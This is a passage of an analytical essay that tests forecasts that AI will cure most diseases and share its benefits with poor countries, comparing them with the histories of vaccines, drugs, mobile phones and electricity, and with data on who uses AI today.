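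Amodei is less sure about delivering cures than about the science. He lists corruption, weak institutions and people's suspicion of treatments that work as obstacles, and says success will take a huge effort from AI companies, governments and donors. He also worries about an "opt-out problem", in which people who refuse AI's benefits fall further and further behind. He thinks it would be wrong to force them, but expects the problem to fade because most people eventually adopt health technologies when the choice is their own. Even so, he expects people in poorer countries "won't fully catch up, at least not in the first few years".

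The eradication campaigns are good evidence for the claim about reaching half of people. Cases of polio, Guinea worm and yaws each fell by at least 90 percent within 12 years, so a well-funded programme can eliminate most cases in about a decade. The campaigns are poor evidence for reaching nearly everyone, since polio cases had fallen by 99.8 percent by 2000 and the disease still paralyses children. Amodei's figure for polio also leaves out vaccine-derived virus, which paralysed more than four times as many people as wild virus in the year he wrote.

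His account of ordinary drugs is weaker. He writes that drugs are hard to develop but that people generally get and use them afterwards. That is fair compared with nuclear power, one of his contrasts. But after 11 years, the hepatitis C tablets had reached only 20 percent of patients worldwide, and 2 percent in the WHO's African region. Phones are also a misleading comparison, because people know when they want one, while most people with hepatitis C do not know they are ill.

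### Half of what, and by when?

The most natural meaning of "half of the benefits" is that half of the people who need the new products have received them, which health agencies already measure for many vaccines and drugs. The phrase could also mean that half of the new products are on sale in each poor country. By that test, lenacapavir had reached southern Africa once its first thousand doses arrived. Or it could mean that people in poor countries gain half as much healthy life as people in rich ones, which would depend heavily on which diseases companies choose to target.

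The forecast is more demanding than it looks because its ten years start when powerful AI arrives. New cures would keep appearing throughout that period, so many would have little time to spread. Suppose regulators approve the first ones two years after powerful AI arrives, and the rest at a steady rate until year ten. By year ten, the average cure would have been on the market for only four years. The table uses the ranges from the histories and assumes that coverage rises in a straight line between the known points.

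| How every cure spreads | Average coverage in year ten |
|---|---|
| Strong campaign, fastest (half in 1 year, 90 percent in 8) | 64 percent |
| Strong campaign, slowest (half in 5 years, 90 percent in 15) | 37 percent |
| Ordinary health care, fastest (half in 15 years) | 13 percent |
| Ordinary health care, slowest (half in 40 years) | 5 percent |

Amodei's forecast can therefore come true only if nearly every cure has a strong campaign running close to the best pace on record. Governments and health agencies have run only eight eradication campaigns, whereas a century of medical progress would produce many new products. If a fifth of the cures had the fastest kind of campaign and the rest spread at the fastest ordinary pace, average coverage would be under a quarter.

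Combining products in one campaign would save visits, though the combined campaign in West New Britain got azithromycin to only 55 percent of residents.

### What Amodei and others have forecast since

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described his earlier essay as the "dream" of a civilisation that had already dealt with AI's risks. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, quotes him as writing in August that most people now find talk of AI curing cancer deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". An OpenAI employee replied that people would also judge AI companies on prices and access.

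Amodei still kept making forecasts, saying in late August that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026) reported the same forecast in September.

In November he went further in a video for people who might buy shares in Anthropic, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that his 2024 timeline depended on the arrival of powerful AI and that he had set a different goal for each disease. In the essay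 he thought cancer deaths and new cases might fall by 95 percent or more. He expected doctors to prevent Alzheimer's but perhaps not to reverse the damage in people who already had it, and for heart disease he forecast only better treatment. The video left out these details, and a chief executive selling shares has an obvious reason to be optimistic.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could end all disease, possibly within ten years (Business Today, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years*, 2025). He also runs Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. In November 2026 it raised $5 billion, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, 2026). Hassabis said the money would help move its first drugs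 "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

At the median pace of 8.3 years, a drug that had entered trials on the day of that announcement would finish in March 2035, a month before Hassabis's ten years end. Drugs with very large effects could move faster, and other companies' drugs are further along. But cures for nearly every disease would still need to be in trials very soon, and there would be almost no time left to deliver them.

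Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in early November 2026 that AI would make significant progress in biology and health over the next 12 to 18 months. TechSpot reported his remark and also said that medical experts rejected Amodei's date because trials take so long.

### Coverage ten years after approval

An easier test ignores discovery and trials and gives each cure a full ten years from approval. The histories give ranges only for reaching half and 90 percent of patients, so the time to reach 95 percent must come from the model with unequal rates. In that model, reaching 95 percent takes 1.3 times as long as reaching 90 percent if everyone is equally easy to reach, 1.6 times with a mild spread in how easy patients are to reach, and 2.1 times with the exponential spread. A strong campaign that takes 8 to 15 years to reach 90 percent therefore takes about 10 to 32 years to reach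 95 percent.

No trial has yet measured how much AI speeds up the delivery of a drug or vaccine. The table shows the historical times divided by two and by ten, to help estimate how much AI would have to speed up delivery for the forecasts to come true.

| Threshold and route | Historical speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, strong campaign | 1 to 5 years | 6 months to 2.5 years | 6 months or less |
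| Half, ordinary health care | 15 to 40 years | 8 to 20 years | 1.5 to 4 years |
| 95 percent, strong campaign | 10 to 32 years | 5 to 16 years | 1 to 3 years |
| 95 percent, ordinary health care | 65 years or more | 33 years or more | 7 years or more |

A reasonable forecast is that a cure with a strong campaign will reach half of patients within ten years of approval, even if AI does nothing to improve delivery. Without a campaign, delivery would have to become 1.5 to 4 times faster to reach half in that time. Reaching 95 percent is much harder. At the pace of Egypt's hepatitis C programme, it would take slightly more than ten years, assuming everyone is equally easy to reach, and few countries share Egypt's advantages.

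The ranges are probably too optimistic about the poorest countries. Covid-19 vaccines drew more money and attention than most new medicines get, yet only about a third of people in low-income countries have received a first dose.

The right-hand column also assumes that AI helps the people who are hardest to reach as much as everyone else. That is unlikely where an armed group bans vaccinators, so a programme with good machines could move quickly at first and then stall. The table would not apply to a gene drive, which spreads without anyone having to treat patients one by one.

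| Forecast | What the speaker promises | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024: 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Cures exist | Needs a record broken, with many drugs approved at the speed of a Covid-19 vaccine |
| Amodei, 2024: perhaps half of the benefits reach the poorest countries | About half of people have the cures | Fits the histories for cures with a strong campaign, and needs a record broken for the rest |
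| Hassabis, 2025: the end of all disease, possibly in ten years | Nearly everyone has the cures | Needs several records broken if taken literally, and cannot fail because of "possibly" |
| Brockman, 2026: significant strides in 12 to 18 months | Better treatments | Too vague to fail |
| Amodei, 2026: four groups of illness gone in under ten years | Nearly everyone has the cures | Needs several records broken |

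An illness becomes a relic only when almost nobody has it any more, though Amodei and Hassabis may only mean that cures will exist. None of Amodei's four illnesses is an infection that a programme could stop by treating most people. Even smallpox, which already had a good vaccine, took nearly 11 years to disappear after the intensified programme began.

### Have forecasts about AI been too slow?

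People who expected AI to follow historical precedent have often been badly wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had also forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September.

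Someone who points to 50-year vaccine histories could be making the same mistake. Some of the surprises were about how much people used AI, not just what it could do. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the true figure was 5.7 percent.

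Some forecasts were accurate, though. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks it checked, including FrontierMath, where the forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7. The exception was a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

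Forecasts that AI would replace workers have done worse than forecasts of what it can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. The only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a tiny sample, and the site chooses the most publicized predictions, but the split is what we would expect if AI takes longer to spread through workplaces than to gain new abilities.

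Official delivery targets have nearly always been too early. Polio and Guinea worm still exist more than 25 years after the first target dates for eradicating them, although the people who set those dates knew the diseases well and had vaccines or filters that worked. Expert knowledge may not make forecast dates much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions about technology and global risks, and subject experts did no better overall than superforecasters.

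The two kinds of error have a plausible explanation. An AI company can improve its model by buying more computers and hiring more researchers, and it gains revenue whenever a paying customer signs up. Delivering a cure requires nurses, roads, a budget and patients who agree to treatment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that AI's benefits arrive when people put it to use, which takes much longer than building it.

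Their argument would weaken if AI could also supply the nurse and the vehicle. Todd's record is a good reason to expect both the robots and the cures sooner than most people do. A forecaster who takes it seriously should move the date of discovery earlier and allow for faster delivery than any on record. But the central estimate for delivery should stay based on past deliveries until a national programme using AI is faster.

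Todd also gives a rough correction for forecasts by company leaders, who have been slightly too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen. Stretching Amodei's "less than a decade" in the same way would put the end of the four diseases he names between 2036 and 2056. The correction is based on short-term forecasts about software, so it is probably too small for medicine.

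### Writing a forecast that can fail

A forecast of a cure needs to name the product, the population, the share of that population that will receive it and the year. Otherwise, scoring it is a matter of judgment. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores each of the essay's 18 predictions out of 100, and an AI model adjusts the scores each week under fixed rules. On 30 November 2026 the prediction about poor countries stood at 10, which does not mean that 10 percent of people there had received a cure. That week the score for preventing infectious disease fell by two points because three countries had lost their measles elimination status, which had nothing to do with AI. No AI-discovered drug has yet received full approval in the United States, so there are almost no recipients to count.

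Amodei's forecast could become testable with a few changes.

| Part | In the 2024 essay | A version that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI-driven health benefits | The first AI-designed drug that the WHO recommends for drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Population | The poorest countries | Everyone who develops drug-resistant tuberculosis in low-income countries |
| Share | Maybe 50 percent | At least 50 percent start treatment with the drug |
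| Year | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | The tenth full year after the drug's first approval |

The forecaster should also name the source of the figures, here the WHO's yearly tuberculosis report, and give a probability. A forecast that depends on powerful AI should name a person or organisation to decide whether it has arrived, and a date after which the forecast lapses. Otherwise the forecaster can always say that powerful AI has not arrived yet. Probabilities for several years are better than one date because they also show how long the forecaster thinks the slow part could last.

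The most important detail in a forecast is the population it counts. In 2025, 42 percent of people being treated for drug-resistant tuberculosis were on a new six-month course, up from 18 percent the year before. A forecast that the course will reach half of treated patients might come true within a year or two. But only 42 percent of people who developed the disease started any treatment, so the new course reached about 18 percent of everyone who developed it. If every treated patient took the new course and nothing else changed, it would still reach only 42 percent of the people who need it.

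## Testing the claim that everyone will share in AI's gains

The forecast that cures will reach poor countries is part of a wider promise that everyone will share in the gains from transformative AI. This promise can mean that everyone will have access to AI products, benefit from using them, or get a share of the income they generate. Good evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others.

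A hypothetical farmer has an AI advice service on her phone. She has access once the service answers her questions in a language she understands. She benefits if the advice raises her income, which also depends on whether she can afford seed and find a buyer for the crop. She shares in the service's income only if some of it reaches her through stock, taxes or aid.

The history of cures is most relevant to access, because coverage measures the share of patients who get a drug. It is also relevant to benefit, since some people who get a drug are not cured, but it has little relevance to income. A patient cured of hepatitis C gets nearly all the value of the tablets without owning shares in Gilead, but a translator with free access to the best AI model could still lose her job to it.

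### Late arrival and light use

Economists have measured the adoption lag of other inventions, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, and newer technologies had shorter lags.

A technology can arrive in a country and still be rare there. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separated the two problems for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Leaving out an allowance for national income, they fitted a curve of roughly this form to each technology in each country:

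ln(use) = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant a depends mainly on how intensively the country uses the technology after adopting it, and b and c set the shape of the curve.

A long lag matters less as time passes. Suppose c is 1 and two countries differ only in their lags, which are 20 and 50 years. Sixty years after the invention, the slower country has had the technology for 10 years and the faster one for 40, so the slower one uses a quarter as much. Two hundred years after the invention, the slower country has had it for 150 years and the faster one for 180, so the slower one uses 83 percent as much. But a country with a lower value of a stays behind by the same proportion forever.

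Comin and Mestieri found that the delay before new technologies arrive had shrunk faster in poor countries than in rich ones, so arrival times are now more similar. But non-Western countries used the average technology only 47 percent as intensively as Western ones, and this gap was wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In their model, differences in how technologies spread account for about 75 percent of that increase, with late arrival mattering most in the nineteenth century and less intensive use in the twentieth.

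The 75 percent figure needs some care, because the model does not explain the barriers to using a technology. If bad government or missing roads keep a country poor and also keep its people from using machines, sending more machines would close little of the income gap.

Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report more hopeful evidence in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*. For a typical technology, differences between countries shrank by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. The two results are compatible because poor countries can catch up on each old technology while new ones open new gaps.

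The newest estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization. It covers 31 technologies, including mobile networks, and reports an average lag of 41 years. After allowing for income, developing economies used the average technology 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Intensity of use in developing economies, compared with advanced ones |
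|---|---|---|---|
| Landline telephone | 1876 | 51 years | 28 percent |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years | 46 percent |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 years | 76 percent |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years | 43 percent |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 44 percent |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years | 135 percent |

Fink and colleagues interpret the last row, which appears to break with the historical pattern, as evidence that developing countries can skip a stage and catch up. But their data for 2G, 3G and 4G include everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. Mobile phones and the internet also arrived quickly, yet developing economies use them less than half as intensively as developed economies do.

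The figure for kidney transplants is probably too optimistic, since it covers only 24 countries and the poorest countries seldom have such data. The researchers also excluded 43 percent of all their estimates as implausible or imprecise.

### Mobile phones and electricity

Mobile phones in Africa are the best example of a technology spreading through markets. Fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline in much of sub-Saharan Africa, but mobile networks reached roughly half the region's adults within two decades, according to the newsletter Under Development. Phones also benefited people who owned no part of a phone company. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2 percent of the country's households, and the poorest gained the most.

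Even this success took about as long as the faster drugs and vaccines delivered through ordinary health care, which took 15 to 40 years to reach half of people. Phones also had a big advantage over most medicines because buyers didn't need a diagnosis.

Electricity, by contrast, has been on sale for more than 140 years, yet about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly half the population, still do not have it, even though it is clearly useful. Mobile phones spread faster partly because a phone company can put up one mast and sell small amounts of airtime to everyone in range, while an electricity company has to run a wire to each house and then sells a poor family very little power.

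An AI service on a phone needs electricity and mobile internet. Of every 100 people in sub-Saharan Africa, 13 live outside the range of mobile internet, 60 live within range but do not use it, and 27 use it. The cheapest internet device costs the poorest fifth of people about 99 percent of a month's income. Building more masts would help the 13 people out of range, but the 60 who don't use it need cheaper phones, a way to charge them, and a reason to go online.

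### Who uses AI now

AI gained more than 1.2 billion users in under three years, faster than the internet did, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The newest worldwide estimate, for the second quarter of 2026, is 18.8 percent, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

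| Period | Global North (mostly richer countries) | Global South (mostly poorer countries) | Gap | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 percent | 13.1 percent | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 percent | 14.1 percent | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 percent | 15.4 percent | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8 percent | 16.2 percent | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

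The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft stresses, but the ratio has barely changed, so the share of users is growing at nearly the same rate in both groups. Two S-shaped curves show this pattern early on if one starts later than the other. A logistic curve through the first and last rows would reach half of working-age people in about 2029 in the Global North and about 2033 in the Global South. On that projection, AI would spread faster in poorer countries than phones did in Africa. But the same kind of curve greatly overestimated the spread of the measles vaccine, and the Global South includes many middle-income countries that are much better connected than the poorest.

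Differences within each group are large. The United Arab Emirates reached 73.3 percent in the second quarter and Thailand 13.4 percent, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). IT-Online reported 23.1 percent in the first quarter for South Africa, where income per person is similar to Thailand's. Language may be part of the reason, since AI models have long worked best in English.

Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that its estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimates also count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

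The divide is steeper in how much people use AI. *Under Development* cites Anthropic figures that give a country a score of 1 if its share of the use of Claude, the company's AI model, matches its share of population. Singapore scores 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so use per person is about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. These figures cover one company's product and compare countries at opposite ends of the scale, but they fit the older pattern, in which a technology arrives almost everywhere and people in rich countries use it far more.

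### What keeps people from using it

Microsoft also compares AI use with the things it depends on. The result resembles the steps at which patients drop out before they are cured.

| Of every 100 people | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98 | 89 |
| Use the internet | 90 | 66 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70 | 48 |
| Used generative AI in early 2026 (ages 15 to 64 only) | 28 | 15 |

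In the Global South, about 32 people use AI for every 100 who have basic digital skills. If the South caught up with the North on electricity, internet and skills, and the newly skilled people took up AI at the same rate, use would rise from 15.4 to about 22.4 percent. That would close 7 of the 12 percentage points between the two groups. The other 5 may be due to price, language, or a lack of office work that AI could help with.

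The true effect could be smaller, because people who get their first connection next year will probably be poorer than those already online. It could also be larger if AI gives people a reason to go online.

AI companies have quickly lowered the language barrier. On one widely used test of general knowledge, OpenAI's models answered about 50 percent of questions correctly in Japanese in 2023 and about 80 percent in 2024. South Korea's share of users grew by 43 percent between mid-2025 and early 2026, Thailand's by 36 percent and Japan's by 34 percent. Microsoft cites better support for local languages as a main reason, but national AI policies were changing at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from language support.

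### Who gains once they have it

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's AI tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 40th from the top. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor helped pupils in one of the world's poorest countries but also widened the gap between them. Because Google tested its own product, an independent replication would be useful.

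Farming has a longer record of uneven gains. High-yield seeds were in principle available to everyone during the Green Revolution, the spread of new crop varieties from the 1960s, but a review of studies found that inequality rose between farms and between regions. Programmes that only taught better methods often raised farmers' knowledge but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits, often because farmers had no credit to buy supplies or no market for a bigger crop.

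The poorest gained most from M-Pesa. It dealt with a problem that poor families already had, the cost and danger of moving cash, and they needed to buy little else to use it. An AI tutor, by contrast, helps most if the pupil can already read the questions.

AI can also work less well for poor users. Under Development cites a skin-diagnosis app whose makers reported about 70 percent accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five guesses included the right diagnosis 17 percent of the time. On a new set of West African cases, AI models from 2025 scored under 20 percent for some neglected diseases, including yaws and leprosy. More data from these places could fix much of this, but collecting it costs money, and there is little profit in serving patients with diseases like yaws.

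### Markets, foundations and ownership

Optimists expect competition and falling prices to spread the gains, as they did with phones. AI shares some of the phone's advantages, and a company can add a new language without building a factory. But a market can run out of customers even after the price falls sharply, as happened with hepatitis C tablets in India and Pakistan. A free chatbot could likewise stop spreading once it has reached the people who own a phone and can read.

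Development agencies put more weight on the conditions countries need in order to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as constraints. It recommends that poorer countries adapt cheap "small AI" to local languages and particular tasks rather than try to build the most advanced models. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy.

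An optimist can reply that AI is so valuable that someone will profit from supplying the electricity and phones. *Under Development* argues that several obstacles usually occur together, so an investor who removes one earns little, and that 140 years of useful electricity have not been enough to connect everyone. This is a strong argument about the past, but it would weaken if robots made it cheap to wire a village, which nobody has yet shown they can do.

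The same newsletter argues that owning the most advanced models is worth far more than using them. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and run such models, and own all of the top fifty. The countries that own these models are not always the ones that use AI most. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* notes that the United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks 21st in use. The share of people who use AI is almost twice as high in Singapore as in the United States, though Singapore owns none of the top fifty models.

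The value of a share in AI income depends heavily on how large that income becomes. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $100 billion in yearly revenue by July 2026. If 1 percent of that went to the 600 million Africans without electricity, each would get $1.67 a year. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues, 2024) cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could add $17 trillion to $25 trillion a year to the world economy. One percent of the lower figure would give each of those 600 million people $283 a year, about a quarter of a year's income for someone living on $3 a day.

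Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI remains a tool for workers or replaces them. If people keep earning wages by working with AI, access, skills and electricity matter most. If AI does the work alone, wages shrink and the gains go to whoever owns the systems. Low-income countries might feel this later than high-income ones, because about 57 percent of their workers are in farming, compared with 3 percent. For the same reason, AI that mainly does office work has less to offer them in the meantime.

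### What AI companies have promised and paid for

Ben-Ishai and colleagues, who all worked for Google or its parent company Alphabet, wrote that AI's economic benefits "will not come automatically" and that AI could make existing economic problems worse. They called for joint action by developers, users, governments and trainers. This is more candid than a promise of shared prosperity, but it doesn't commit Google to any specific action.

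In February 2026 twelve organisations, including Anthropic, the Gates Foundation and Google's foundation, set a target of 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030. Each pathway is a practical guide based on a real AI project, with reusable software and other materials. *100 AI Diffusion Pathways by 2030* (2026), published by EkStep Foundation, an Indian non-profit and one of the initiative's founders, gives a promising example. An AI farming adviser took nine months to build in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Using the guide from that project, Ethiopia built a similar one in three months, and the Indian dairy cooperative Amul then built one in three weeks.

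Those times end at the launch of each service, so they do not measure how quickly farmers took it up. In Maharashtra about 3 million of 16 million farmers use the adviser. Taking part in the scheme requires no money, and a pathway counts towards the target once it is complete enough for another organisation to start from. The twelve could therefore meet their target without reaching any particular number of people. Smallpox managers had a similar problem when they counted vaccinations, and could judge progress more easily once they counted cases.

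Some promises do have funding. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million for AI in 1,000 clinics, or $50,000 a clinic. At the Kenyan tool's price of four cents a patient, that would pay for 1.25 million consultations at each clinic, so the software is affordable. The money would do more good if much of it went to staff, tests and drugs.

In October 2025, OpenAI's non-profit foundation, which owns part of the company, made a much larger commitment of $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks. Because the foundation's wealth grows with the company, this comes closer to sharing AI's income than a grant for software does. But neither purpose is specific to poor countries, and the people who might benefit own none of the shares.

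### Where the comparison with cures fails

For several reasons, AI should spread faster than a cure. Companies can copy software at almost no cost, and software doesn't need refrigeration or expire in storage. Improvements reach every user at once, whereas a better vaccine requires another round of visits. One user can help many others, as when a health worker consults an AI model for a whole village, so a count of users can understate how many people benefit.

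Copying AI is not quite free, because each answer uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. People also have to keep using AI to keep benefiting, so it is more like lenacapavir, whose protection ends when the injections stop, than a one-dose cure. A company can also raise the price of its AI or withdraw a free version.

The comparison is also too generous to AI because companies have no commercial reason to look for the last user. Eradication campaigns send workers to find the last patients because one missed case can restart an epidemic, but a person without AI doesn't endanger the people who have it. The closest medical comparison is a non-infectious illness, where the benefit to each person has to justify the cost of reaching them.

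People who go without AI may also lose from its spread. An unvaccinated child is safer when the neighbours are vaccinated, but a farmer without AI could earn less if neighbours with better advice grow more and prices fall. Other people without AI may not need it. Health agencies can calculate measles vaccine coverage because they know roughly who needs the vaccine, but nobody has agreed on who needs AI, or for what, so a claim that it will reach everyone cannot yet be checked against a coverage figure.
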